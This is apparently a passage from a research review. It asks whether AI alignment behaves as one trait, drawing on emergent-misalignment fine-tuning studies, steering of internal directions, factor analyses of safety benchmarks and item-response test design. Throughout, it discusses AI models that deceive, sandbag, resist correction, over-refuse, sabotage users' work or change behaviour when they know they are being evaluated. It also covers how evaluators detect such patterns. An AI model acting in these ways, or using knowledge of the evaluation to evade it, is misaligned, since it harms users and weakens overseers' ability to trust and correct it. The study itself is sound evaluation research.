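| Ministral-3-14B | 0.462 | 0.644 | 0.641 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.354 | 0.311 | 0.446 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.254 | 0.162 | 0.583 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.244 | 0.191 | 0.334 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.241 | 0.173 | 0.587 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.235 | 0.178 | 0.408 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.425 | 6.4 |

Abusive content and anti-human sentiment rise roughly together, except in Ministral. In the three Gemma models, deception rises much more than expected from the other two behaviours. The raw rates show the same pattern, with a ratio of 1.4 to 1.9 for the Gemma models and 0.6 to 0.8 for the rest. However, the models may have different loadings, so comparing training sets applied to the same model is a stricter test.

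Domingues and colleagues removed that comparison from their main analysis of structure by subtracting each dataset's average profile before running a principal components analysis on all 104 fine-tuned models. The first component then accounted for 77.5% of the variance and had positive weights on all eight behaviours. Deception dominated the second component (9.8%), and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons dominated the third (4.1%).

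A first component that large suggests a common cause, but that cause could be how much fine-tuning changes each model. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset (an average shift of 0.001), possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral changed most, with an average shift of 0.565. If some models learn more from the same data, all eight behaviours will shift further in those models, even if the behaviours come from eight separate habits.

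The differences between datasets fit a single cause less well. With one cause and fixed loadings, the same behaviour should have the largest shift for every dataset, but deception had the largest shift for only nine of the 13. Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Part of this could be a floor effect, because two models with a rate of zero on eight questions can still be misaligned to different degrees.

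The result for the sycophancy prompts is much like that for the item about regret. Averaged over models and datasets, the shift was 0.248 on prompts about politics and 0.005 (95% interval −0.126 to 0.033) on prompts that ask the model whether it is sure of its answer. For one sycophancy trait to explain this, the political prompts would need a loading more than seven times as large. By contrast, shifts were similar across six groups of prompts about anti-human sentiment (0.209 to 0.266), and between the two types of MASK scenario used as the deception test, well-known facts (0.451) and facts supplied in the prompt (0.400). A single trait with similar loadings would produce similar shifts, but these figures are averages over many training runs and could hide differences between datasets.

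Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The automatic judges also agreed least with human labels on deception and weapons, the two behaviours that departed most from the common pattern. As in a tetrad test, random judging errors would have little effect on the proportions, but a judge that mis-scored the style of answers from models trained on one dataset would distort them.

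Some apparent effects of fine-tuning come from irrelevant features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once. Control datasets can also produce shifts. Domingues and colleagues' control for insecure code, which used different prompts from the harmful set, shifted Ministral by 0.275, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090.

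### Internal directions as candidate causes

Fine-tuning changes a disposition indirectly, if at all. Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A *direction* is a pattern across these numbers. Researchers can add the pattern to the activations, which is called steering, or remove it. A direction that controls several behaviours is a candidate for η, and evaluators can increase or decrease it themselves.

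Wang and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, and tested the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better.

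However, different features changed different behaviours. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. If both behaviours had one latent cause and positive loadings, anything that acted through that cause would raise or lower both together. Wang and colleagues' results fit several related causes better than one general cause of misalignment.

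Nadaf reports stronger evidence that narrow training works through something shared across subjects. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

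The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so part of the result may only reflect this failed training. Nadaf measured one overall rate of misalignment, which shows that the directions matter but not whether they affect different behaviours in proportion. Independently fine-tuned models shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with about 0.11 by chance. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) inserts the outputs of single components from fine-tuned models into the original model to test whether the same components matter each time.

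The evidence for a single control is strongest for refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. The kinds ranged from refusing to help with crimes to declining requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but steering along nearly all of them had the same effect. In one test, Gemma 2 9B normally refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, and steering along any of the directions raised both rates to at least 92%.

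This fits a single tendency to refuse, like the caution in the running example. But two rates that both start at 50% and end near 100% must rise by about the same amount, whatever causes them. Weaker steering would test proportionality better because it would leave both rates well below 100%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) chooses the steering strength that gives the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. That is sensible for showing an effect, but an evaluator testing proportionality would want the results at every strength.

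When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that refusal depends on regions of up to five dimensions rather than one direction. So the mechanism inside a model can be more complicated than a single factor, even though *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found mostly one factor behind refusals of different harms.

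### Interventions that change several things at once

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could make a model less honest, less careful and less knowledgeable, and each change might affect different items. Domingues and colleagues found that Ministral became the most misaligned model and also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability. The link between lost ability and misalignment was weak across all the fine-tuned models, but a rejection can still reflect side effects of the training. It can also reflect training that changed the answers to one item directly, without changing the trait. Domingues and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out prompts that resemble the training data.

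The theorem also assumes that scores respond linearly to the latent variable. When Wang and colleagues mixed 5% bad examples into good data, the toxic persona feature became more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. If the feature drives misalignment, its effect on the score has a threshold. Scores on two items with different thresholds could then change in varying proportions even though one cause drives both. Evaluators should therefore avoid items with scores close to 0% or 100% and test each intervention at several strengths.

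An intervention that changes several traits can also make them look like one. In the candour illustration, suppose the two items reflect separate traits, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and training raises each trait by 0.75. The items then rise by 0.60 and 0.525, just as they would if both reflected a single trait that rose by 0.75. Training that targets only one of the traits would reveal the difference. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore count failure to reject a structural model as evidence for it only if the result holds across many treatments and outcomes.

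A single test may also fail to reject because it used too few copies. With three trained copies and three controls, the predicted rise of 0.525 has a 95% margin of about ±0.64, so a second item that did not change at all would still pass.

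## What studies of alignment benchmarks have found

Four studies from 2026 report how alignment or safety scores vary together across AI models. One finds a single factor behind 37 behaviours, and another finds a single factor behind refusals of many kinds of harm. The other two conclude that safety benchmarks measure several different things. All four rely on correlations or factor models, so none can show the direction of causation. However, some of their results are hard to reconcile with a single reflective trait.

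### A general factor in 24 AI models

The broadest claim that alignment is a unified trait comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 AI models from nine developers on 904 scenarios. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting human correction and control) and scheming. Many are conversations in which a simulated user adds pressure turn by turn. In one, the user wants help polishing the financial projections of a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the AI model points out the problem, the user replies that WeWork and Uber lost money too, and then claims to have raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations from 1 to 5, with 5 always the best behaviour.

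Across the 24 AI models, the 37 scores correlate at 0.54 on average, and 95% of the 666 pairs correlate positively. The first principal component accounts for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. Cronbach's alpha is 0.978. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct, like general intelligence in people.

Most of these figures follow from the average correlation. For k standardised indicators with an average correlation of r, alpha is

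k r / (1 + (k − 1) r) = (37 × 0.54) / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.977

which matches the published value apart from rounding. The first component's share must also be at least (1 + 36 × 0.54)/37, or 55%, however the correlations are arranged. Alpha therefore adds no evidence to the average correlation, and the first component adds little.

Two dispositions could produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose 18 of the behaviours reflect one disposition and 19 reflect another, with correlations of 0.60 within each group and 0.48 between the groups, so that the two dispositions correlate at 0.8. The average correlation is then 0.54 and alpha is 0.98, and the first two components account for 55% and 7% of the variance. Petrova and Burden chose the number of components by parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it explains more variance than expected from random data of the same size. With so few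 AI models, the threshold they report is 14% of the variance, so they would have kept only one component even if there were two dispositions.

Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading on the general component (−0.113), and Petrova and Burden suggest that it may be opposed to general alignment. A loading here is the correlation between a behaviour and the component. With 24 AI models, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.113 runs from −0.49 to 0.30, so the loading does not differ detectably from zero. Self-preservation's most negative correlation with another behaviour is −0.26, and its interval, from −0.60 to 0.16, also includes zero. Both intervals treat the AI models as independent, and allowing for model families would widen them. The data do suggest that self-preservation is less closely related to the component than most other behaviours, since 35 of the other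 36 loadings are above 0.30.

An AI model gets a high self-preservation score for supporting human control, for example by saying that its developers should keep a switch that can terminate it. The negative loading, if real, would therefore be bad news, because it would mean that models with better overall scores support such control slightly less. Petrova and Burden interpret it the opposite way, as a sign that better-aligned models are less self-preserving.

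The loadings for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests (0.232), and evaluation awareness (0.365) are also too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 24. Both behaviours have average scores of 4.83 out of 5, and on evaluation awareness only 0.60 points separate the best AI model from the worst. Scores that vary so little cannot correlate strongly with anything unless they contain very little noise. The weak loadings may therefore come from easy scenarios, and the results are not enough to tell whether these behaviours share a cause with the others.

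The general component mostly reflects manipulation and deception. The eight non-manipulation behaviours have an average loading of 0.907, compared with 0.468 for corrigibility. The squared loadings show that the component accounts for 93% of the variance in strategic deception and 22% of the variance in corrigibility. An AI model's score on the component therefore only weakly predicts how the model responds to correction.

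General capability is one candidate for the common cause. For the 19 AI models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability benchmarks, the general component correlates with capability at 0.72, with a wide 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.89. If capability were related to the behaviours only through the general component, comparing equally capable AI models would lower the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36, so capability would explain only part of the correlation.

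Differences between developers could explain part of the remainder. The five highest-scoring models come from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the three lowest from Mistral. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers who apply similar training to every objective could produce the same pattern without a unified construct.

The judge is another possible common cause, because one AI model graded all 37 behaviours. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on a sample of 50 scenarios, and at 0.72 and 0.77 with the scores of two other judge models. A comparison of the three judges also found practically no bias towards Claude models. But the judge and the human raters seldom agreed on which failures had occurred, reaching only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If the judge's general impression of an AI model's style influenced every grade, it would raise all the correlations between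 behaviours. A tetrad test could not detect this either, because the impression would act as a single cause of all the scores.

### Two or three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a larger sample and reached a different conclusion. They estimated each AI model's position on each of eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis of these estimates for 134 AI models. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32, above the usual limit of 0.08. Two factors explained 69%, with a comparative fit index of 0.88. Three factors explained 77%, with an acceptable comparative fit index of 0.97.

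The statistical criteria give different numbers of factors. The comparative fit index and one version of parallel analysis support three, while another version of parallel analysis supports two. RMSEA improves with each added factor but never reaches a good value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with one to four dimensions to 5,055 individual items. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. Predictions for AI models left out of the fitting improved greatly with a second dimension, about half as much again with a third, and only slightly with a fourth. The researchers treat "at least two" as the secure conclusion and use three for description.

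This table shows how the eight benchmarks divide between the three factors.

| Benchmark | Behaviour it rewards | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
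| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness, opposite sign |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health questions that may be harmful in context | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |

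HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlate at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard scores. These correlations count strongly against a single safety trait that improves all eight scores, but not against a single tendency to refuse.

The negative correlation of −0.56 between TruthfulQA and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark is harder to explain as two ends of one tendency, because there is no obvious reason why refusing disguised harmful requests should make an AI model less truthful. The correlation is also too large to be an accident of sampling, even if including models from the same families halves the information in the data. The factors for refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated (0.01), whereas those for refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65.

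However, the factors match the scoring methods exactly. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor are scored by a language model. The two scored by matching set phrases form a second factor, and the two scored by other automatic measures form a third. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, yet AdvBench shares a factor with a set of health questions, and Do-Not-Answer shares one with TruthfulQA.

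There are 210 ways to divide eight benchmarks into a group of four and two pairs, and only one matches the scoring methods, so the match is probably not a coincidence. The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because a classifier and a similarity measure were grouped together after the factors were known. The content of the prompts may still matter. For example, AdvBench's requests are blunt, while the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark disguises its requests through literary style.

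Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations with little extra work by having HarmBench's judge rescore the existing AdvBench replies. If AdvBench then loaded on the refusal factor, phrase matching would explain much of the contextual-harm factor. If AdvBench still loaded on the same factor as Health-ORSC, a real difference in how AI models respond to these prompts would be more plausible.

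### Benchmarks with the same label

A measure of a trait should correlate strongly with other measures of that trait (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). In Kearns's example, if scores on the MATH benchmark correlated no better with another mathematics benchmark than with a geography quiz, there would be little reason to say that either mathematics benchmark measured mathematical ability in particular.

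Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 AI models. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and another four on which the ranking depended on whether models followed the required answer format. Each benchmark had a label for the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. The researchers then calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranks the models.

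Safety benchmarks that shared a label often ranked AI models quite differently. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks that shared a label. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe text), many pairs of benchmarks had correlations around zero or below.

Desai and colleagues made a second comparison using individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one model in which a single trait determines performance on both, and another with a separate trait for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two models predicted answers left out of the fitting, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate traits improved predictions by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label.

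For a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark, the improvement was 0.062, the largest for any pair of labels. Part of that may come from the direction of scoring, because the single trait in this model can only raise both scores or lower both. The rankings are also negatively correlated, at −0.42 on average. This agrees with the results for HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, although most of the benchmarks and many of the AI models are different. The conflict between refusal and over-refusal is therefore the best-supported finding against a single reflective trait of safety.

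Weak correlations within a label are less decisive, since some of the labels are broad. "Unsafe behaviour" covers a sycophancy test, a set of questions about advanced AI risks, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons. There is little reason to expect these three benchmarks to reflect one disposition. On WMDP, a cautious AI model and an ignorant one can get the same score, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions.

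Desai and colleagues also point out that some safety concepts may have several separate parts, like the Apgar score. Their results are evidence against treating all benchmarks that share a label as interchangeable measures of one trait, but they cannot establish whether those benchmarks are formative parts of a broader concept or unrelated tests with the same name.

#### The effect of the scoring format

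Two benchmarks may rank AI models alike because they measure the same concept or because they use the same method. To separate these effects, Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a scoring format. The three formats were multiple choice, free text with an exact expected answer, and free text graded by a language model. Sharing a format raised the predicted correlation by 0.275, and sharing a concept raised it by 0.138. When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept fell to about zero (−0.058).

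The comparison based on language-model judges is less clear than it looks from these numbers. All the refusal benchmarks except one use a language model as judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does. The exception is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, which asks AI models to pick the safe option and ranks them more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal benchmarks. That is good evidence of a format effect for one benchmark, but concept and format almost coincide in the rest, so the regression has little else to separate them. Choosing a safe answer from a list may also be a different skill from refusing a request.

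Bias benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison, because several have separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias were a trait, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate. Instead, each benchmark's gender score correlated mainly with its own race score. The average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark for different target groups than between scores from different benchmarks for the same target group. A general bias against all groups could explain the agreement within a benchmark, but it should also make different benchmarks agree.

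A single benchmark can also measure something other than its stated target. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, has questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased AI model might pick John, but so might one that reasons carelessly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet it was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

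DecodingTrust's fairness test has a similar problem. AI models must predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year from personal details that include race and gender, and the test penalises different predictions for different groups. A model that knows more about existing inequality may therefore score worse. Ignoring sign, the test's correlations with knowledge benchmarks were 0.14 stronger than its correlations with bias benchmarks. By contrast, OR-Bench's over-refusal score was much more closely related to other over-refusal scores than to any type of capability, so the method does not classify every benchmark as a measure of capability.

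Desai and colleagues split the AI models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, and eight of nine key results held in both halves. The ninth, OR-Bench's preference for its own label, had the same direction in each half but was no longer statistically clear. The difference in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38, against 0.21 for the older ones), so it did not come from weak older models.

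In the other check, the researchers had a different language model regrade four of the benchmarks, and all nine results held. The results are therefore unlikely to reflect the quirks of one judge, but they could still reflect errors that language-model judges share, such as a preference for a certain style of refusal.

### Refusals in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues, who studied why safety training works less well in some languages, report that safety is mostly one-dimensional. They gave AI models the 315 prompts of MultiJail, which cover 18 kinds of harm from theft to self-harm, in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply was safe. In a factor analysis, the first eigenvalue (the amount of variance the first factor accounts for) was 7.37 times the second. They required a ratio of at least 3 to treat the data as one-dimensional.

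Two closely related traits could also produce a ratio of this size. In the earlier illustration with 37 behaviours, two dispositions that correlate at 0.8 give a ratio of 8. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin statistic of 0.942, which they describe as "marvelous". This statistic measures whether the indicators have enough in common for a factor analysis to be worthwhile, and a high value is compatible with several factors.

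The residuals left after fitting a single trait are more persuasive evidence. If AI models had separate tendencies to refuse requests about theft and about weapons, the residuals for two theft prompts should correlate more than those for a theft prompt and a weapons prompt. The average residual correlation was 0.027 within a category and 0.004 between categories, both well below 0.2, a common threshold for concern. Refusals in MultiJail therefore seem to have little structure that follows the harm categories.

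The data set behind this result has 61 configurations, made up of 16 AI models run at up to four sampling settings each. Estimated safety differed by an average of 0.044 between two settings of the same AI model, compared with 0.465 between different AI models with similar failure rates. The 61 configurations therefore provide about as much information on differences between AI models as 16 would.

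xAI's Grok models may also account for much of the first factor. The sample contains 16 AI models from five developers. Configurations of Grok gave unsafe replies to between 5.3% and 28.1% of prompts, while no configuration from another developer exceeded 11.8%. If Grok is more permissive about every kind of harm, all 18 categories will correlate across the sample, even if they don't correlate among the other models. Repeating the factor analysis without Grok would test this.

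The result was weaker on a second benchmark, XSafety, which covers 14 kinds of harm. The ratio of eigenvalues was 3.31, just above the threshold, and Zhang and colleagues call the evidence for one dimension borderline. This analysis used 53 configurations, because errors in collecting the replies excluded eight from Google's Gemini family.

### Why the verdicts differ

The four studies asked about different sets of indicators, so their verdicts conflict less than their summaries suggest.

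| Indicators | AI models | Over-refusal included? | Scoring | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 alignment behaviours | 24 | No | One judge for all | One component |
| Refusals of 18 kinds of harm (MultiJail) | 16, in 61 configurations | No | One judge for all | One factor |
| Eight safety benchmarks | 134 | Yes | A different method for most benchmarks | Two or three factors |
| 48 safety and capability benchmarks | 53 | Yes | Several judges, multiple choice and exact answers | Weak agreement within many safety labels |

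The single factor for refusals in MultiJail fits well with the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Both results suggest that AI models differ in a fairly general tendency to refuse harmful requests, at least when language models judge the responses. This is much narrower than the claim that alignment is a single trait, because neither result involves honesty, sycophancy or behaviour at shutdown.

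Scoring direction explains part of the disagreement. In both studies that found one factor, either every refusal counted in an AI model's favour or the scenarios contained no separate test of unnecessary refusal. Neither study could therefore detect the most reliable negative correlation in the literature. If Petrova and Burden added over-refusal as a thirty-eighth behaviour, it might well have a negative loading. However, their rubric includes helpfulness, so it may already penalise some AI models for refusing too readily.

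The two studies that used a single judge found one factor, and the two that mixed scoring methods found more. Four studies are too few to establish a pattern, but a single judge's biases can create a common factor, and mixing methods can make one disposition appear as several factors. A study that graded every reply with at least two methods could measure both effects.

Differences in the kinds of AI models sampled probably matter less than they seem to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included models from about one billion to one trillion parameters, whereas Petrova and Burden tested mostly leading systems. A wider range of sizes should strengthen any common factor due to capability, yet Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found more factors. The number of models is a more likely explanation, since a second factor is much easier to detect with 134 models than with 24.

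The disagreement over bias and refusal labels also arises because one team wrote the scenarios behind the 37 behaviour scores in a common style, while the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared come from dozens of teams with different ideas of what bias or safety means. Some of the 37 behaviours are also close to synonyms. "Deception" and "strategic deception" correlate at 0.93, and there are separate scores for privacy and privacy protection. Several near-copies of one indicator will enlarge the first component in any data set.

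### Tetrads in the published data

No one appears to have published a tetrad test or causal cluster search on alignment items. The nearest work either applies factor models to benchmarks of ability, as Kearns does, or develops these methods without applying them to AI evaluations. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025), an example of the second kind, deals with the constraints behind tetrads in samples where some cases are more likely to be included than others. This could help with alignment data, because developers choose which AI models to release.

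The alignment studies quote too few correlations for an ordinary tetrad, which needs four correlations that link the same four indicators in a ring. Petrova and Burden list the five highest and five lowest of their 666 correlations. These ten values contain no such ring, as all five of the lowest involve self-preservation.

The figures from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allow a rough calculation of the tetrad for HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, though the result is not from their paper. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58, which gives a product of 0.52. If each pair reflects only its own factor and the two factors correlate at 0.65, a benchmark from one pair should correlate with a benchmark from the other at about 0.47. The product of two such correlations is 0.22, so the tetrad, which is the difference between the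 two products, is about 0.30 instead of zero.

By Wishart's formula, this tetrad difference is nearly five standard errors from zero if the 134 AI models are independent, and more than three if similarity within model families halves the effective sample size. The hypothesis that these four scores have a single common cause would therefore very probably fail a tetrad test. The calculation starts from a solution with several factors, so it isn't independent evidence for them, but it does show that the sample is large enough to make a tetrad test on the actual scores worthwhile.

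A failure here could reflect either separate dispositions or different scoring methods, because language models judge HarmBench and SORRY-Bench while phrase matching scores the other two. The test would be more informative if its four indicators were refusals of two kinds of harm, each scored in two ways. If the tetrads failed because indicators with the same scoring method correlated too strongly, the evaluator would attribute the failure to the method. If indicators for the same harm correlated too strongly, separate dispositions would be more likely.

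The 24 AI models in Petrova and Burden's study are too few for the corresponding test of a general alignment factor. In the illustration with two dispositions that correlate at 0.8, if two behaviours are chosen from each group, the product of the two within-group correlations is 0.36 and the product of two between-group correlations is 0.23. That difference is about one standard error with 24 AI models and 2.5 standard errors with 134. Petrova and Burden have released their scenarios and scores, so other researchers could add AI models until the test had a reasonable chance of distinguishing one disposition from two.

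Even a clear result would not show the direction of causation, because none of the four studies changed one behaviour to see whether the others changed too.

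## What the result means for building an evaluation

The structure of a set of items determines which items an evaluator can leave out, how to combine the scores, and how far the total supports predictions about untested situations. That structure is still uncertain for most alignment benchmarks. An evaluator who treats reflective items as formative wastes money on redundant prompts, but the opposite mistake can leave a dangerous behaviour untested. When the evidence is unclear, it is therefore safer to design the evaluation as if the items were formative.

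### Reflective items

If one disposition drives all the items, an evaluator can write a large pool and give each AI model only a sample from it. Items that nearly duplicate others can go. Item response theory, which models the answers to single items, helps to choose the rest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the equation

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where P is the probability of a safe answer, θ is the AI model's position on the latent variable, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The information an item gives about θ is a²P(1 − P). With a discrimination of 2, an item gives information of 1 about an AI model with an even chance of passing it, but only 0.19 about one that passes 95% of the time. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five items of the first kind give a standard error of 0.2, and 25 of the second kind give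 0.46.

A fixed short test uses items that are informative across the whole range of AI models. An adaptive test updates its estimate of θ after every answer and then picks the most informative remaining item, so different AI models get different items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 items for each of their three factors. They chose the items using three quarters of the AI models, predicted the full scores of the remaining models, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

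| Factor | Prediction error, chosen items | Prediction error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing items adaptively rather than at random helped with the first two factors and made almost no difference to the third. Adaptive tests needed about ten items each for HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which have between 296 and 1,318 usable items. Their errors were 18–34% lower than those of ten random items. At 25 items the advantage fell to 4–21%, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection is therefore useful mainly when each response is expensive.

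In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest adaptive test whose ranking of AI models had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
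| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Random items did as well as the items that looked most informative on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items were enough. The SafetyBench data covered only 29 AI models, and each split set aside ten of them for checking. That left 19 models to calibrate more than 11,000 items, so the items that looked most informative may have done so largely by chance. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that item difficulty and discrimination are specific to the AI models tested, so an evaluator should recalibrate a short test when a new generation of models arrives.

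Item response theory can also separate AI models that all score close to 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated positions ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. These differences should be read cautiously, because a model that scores 0.999 on 1,000 items has failed only one of them, so its estimated position depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

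Leaked items are easier to replace when the set is reflective. Suppose an AI model has an 82% chance of passing each item, and the evaluator replaces a fifth of the items with harder ones that the model has a 50% chance of passing. The model's average score falls to about 76% although the model hasn't changed. But if the evaluator has calibrated the new items alongside the old ones, the estimate of θ stays on the same scale. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends recording where each item has been used and any reports of contamination, so that evaluators would know which items to retire.

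The same calibration can expose strange patterns of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told AI models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every HarmBench item or only on some. They then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. With a false alarm rate of 10%, this caught 90% or more of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with caution throughout. A model that is more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model at a different position. Comparing its estimated position with an earlier one caught 84% of those runs. (These models followed an instruction, and one that had learned to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.)

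A successful short test is not evidence that the items are reflective. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) builds short tests by selecting useful items and fitting a regression, without using a latent trait. The regression can use any stable correlation, including one caused by a shared judge. If the full benchmark predicts little about behaviour in real use, a short test made of its best 25 items will also predict little.

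### Formative items

When the items are parts of a construct, an evaluator has to list the parts before writing any prompts. The list should come from an account of what could go wrong, because a search through existing benchmarks will miss whatever nobody has tested. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmark questions with the capabilities named in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or carrying out AI research, so no weighting of the questions could produce a score for loss of control. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports that an audit of this kind covered 194,955 questions, and that 61.6% of the relevant coverage went to hallucination.

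An evaluator should never drop a formative item because it correlates weakly with the others. Suppose an evaluation has five equally weighted parts: honesty, refusal of harmful requests, privacy, fairness and sabotage. The first four correlate with one another at 0.5, and sabotage correlates with each of them at only 0.05. Cronbach's alpha is 0.70 with all five parts and 0.80 without sabotage, so standard advice on reliability would favour removing sabotage.

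Suppose AI model A scores 90 on the first four parts and 20 on sabotage, while model B scores 80 on all five. Higher scores are better on every part. With all five parts, A averages 76 and B averages 80. If the evaluator removes the sabotage part, A's average rises to 90 and B's stays at 80. The shorter evaluation is more reliable by the usual statistic, but it gives a higher average to the model that sabotages its users' work.

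The same problem arises with Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours. Self-preservation has a negative loading, so a rule that removes poorly fitting items would remove it first, even though it is one of the behaviours an evaluator would most want to keep.

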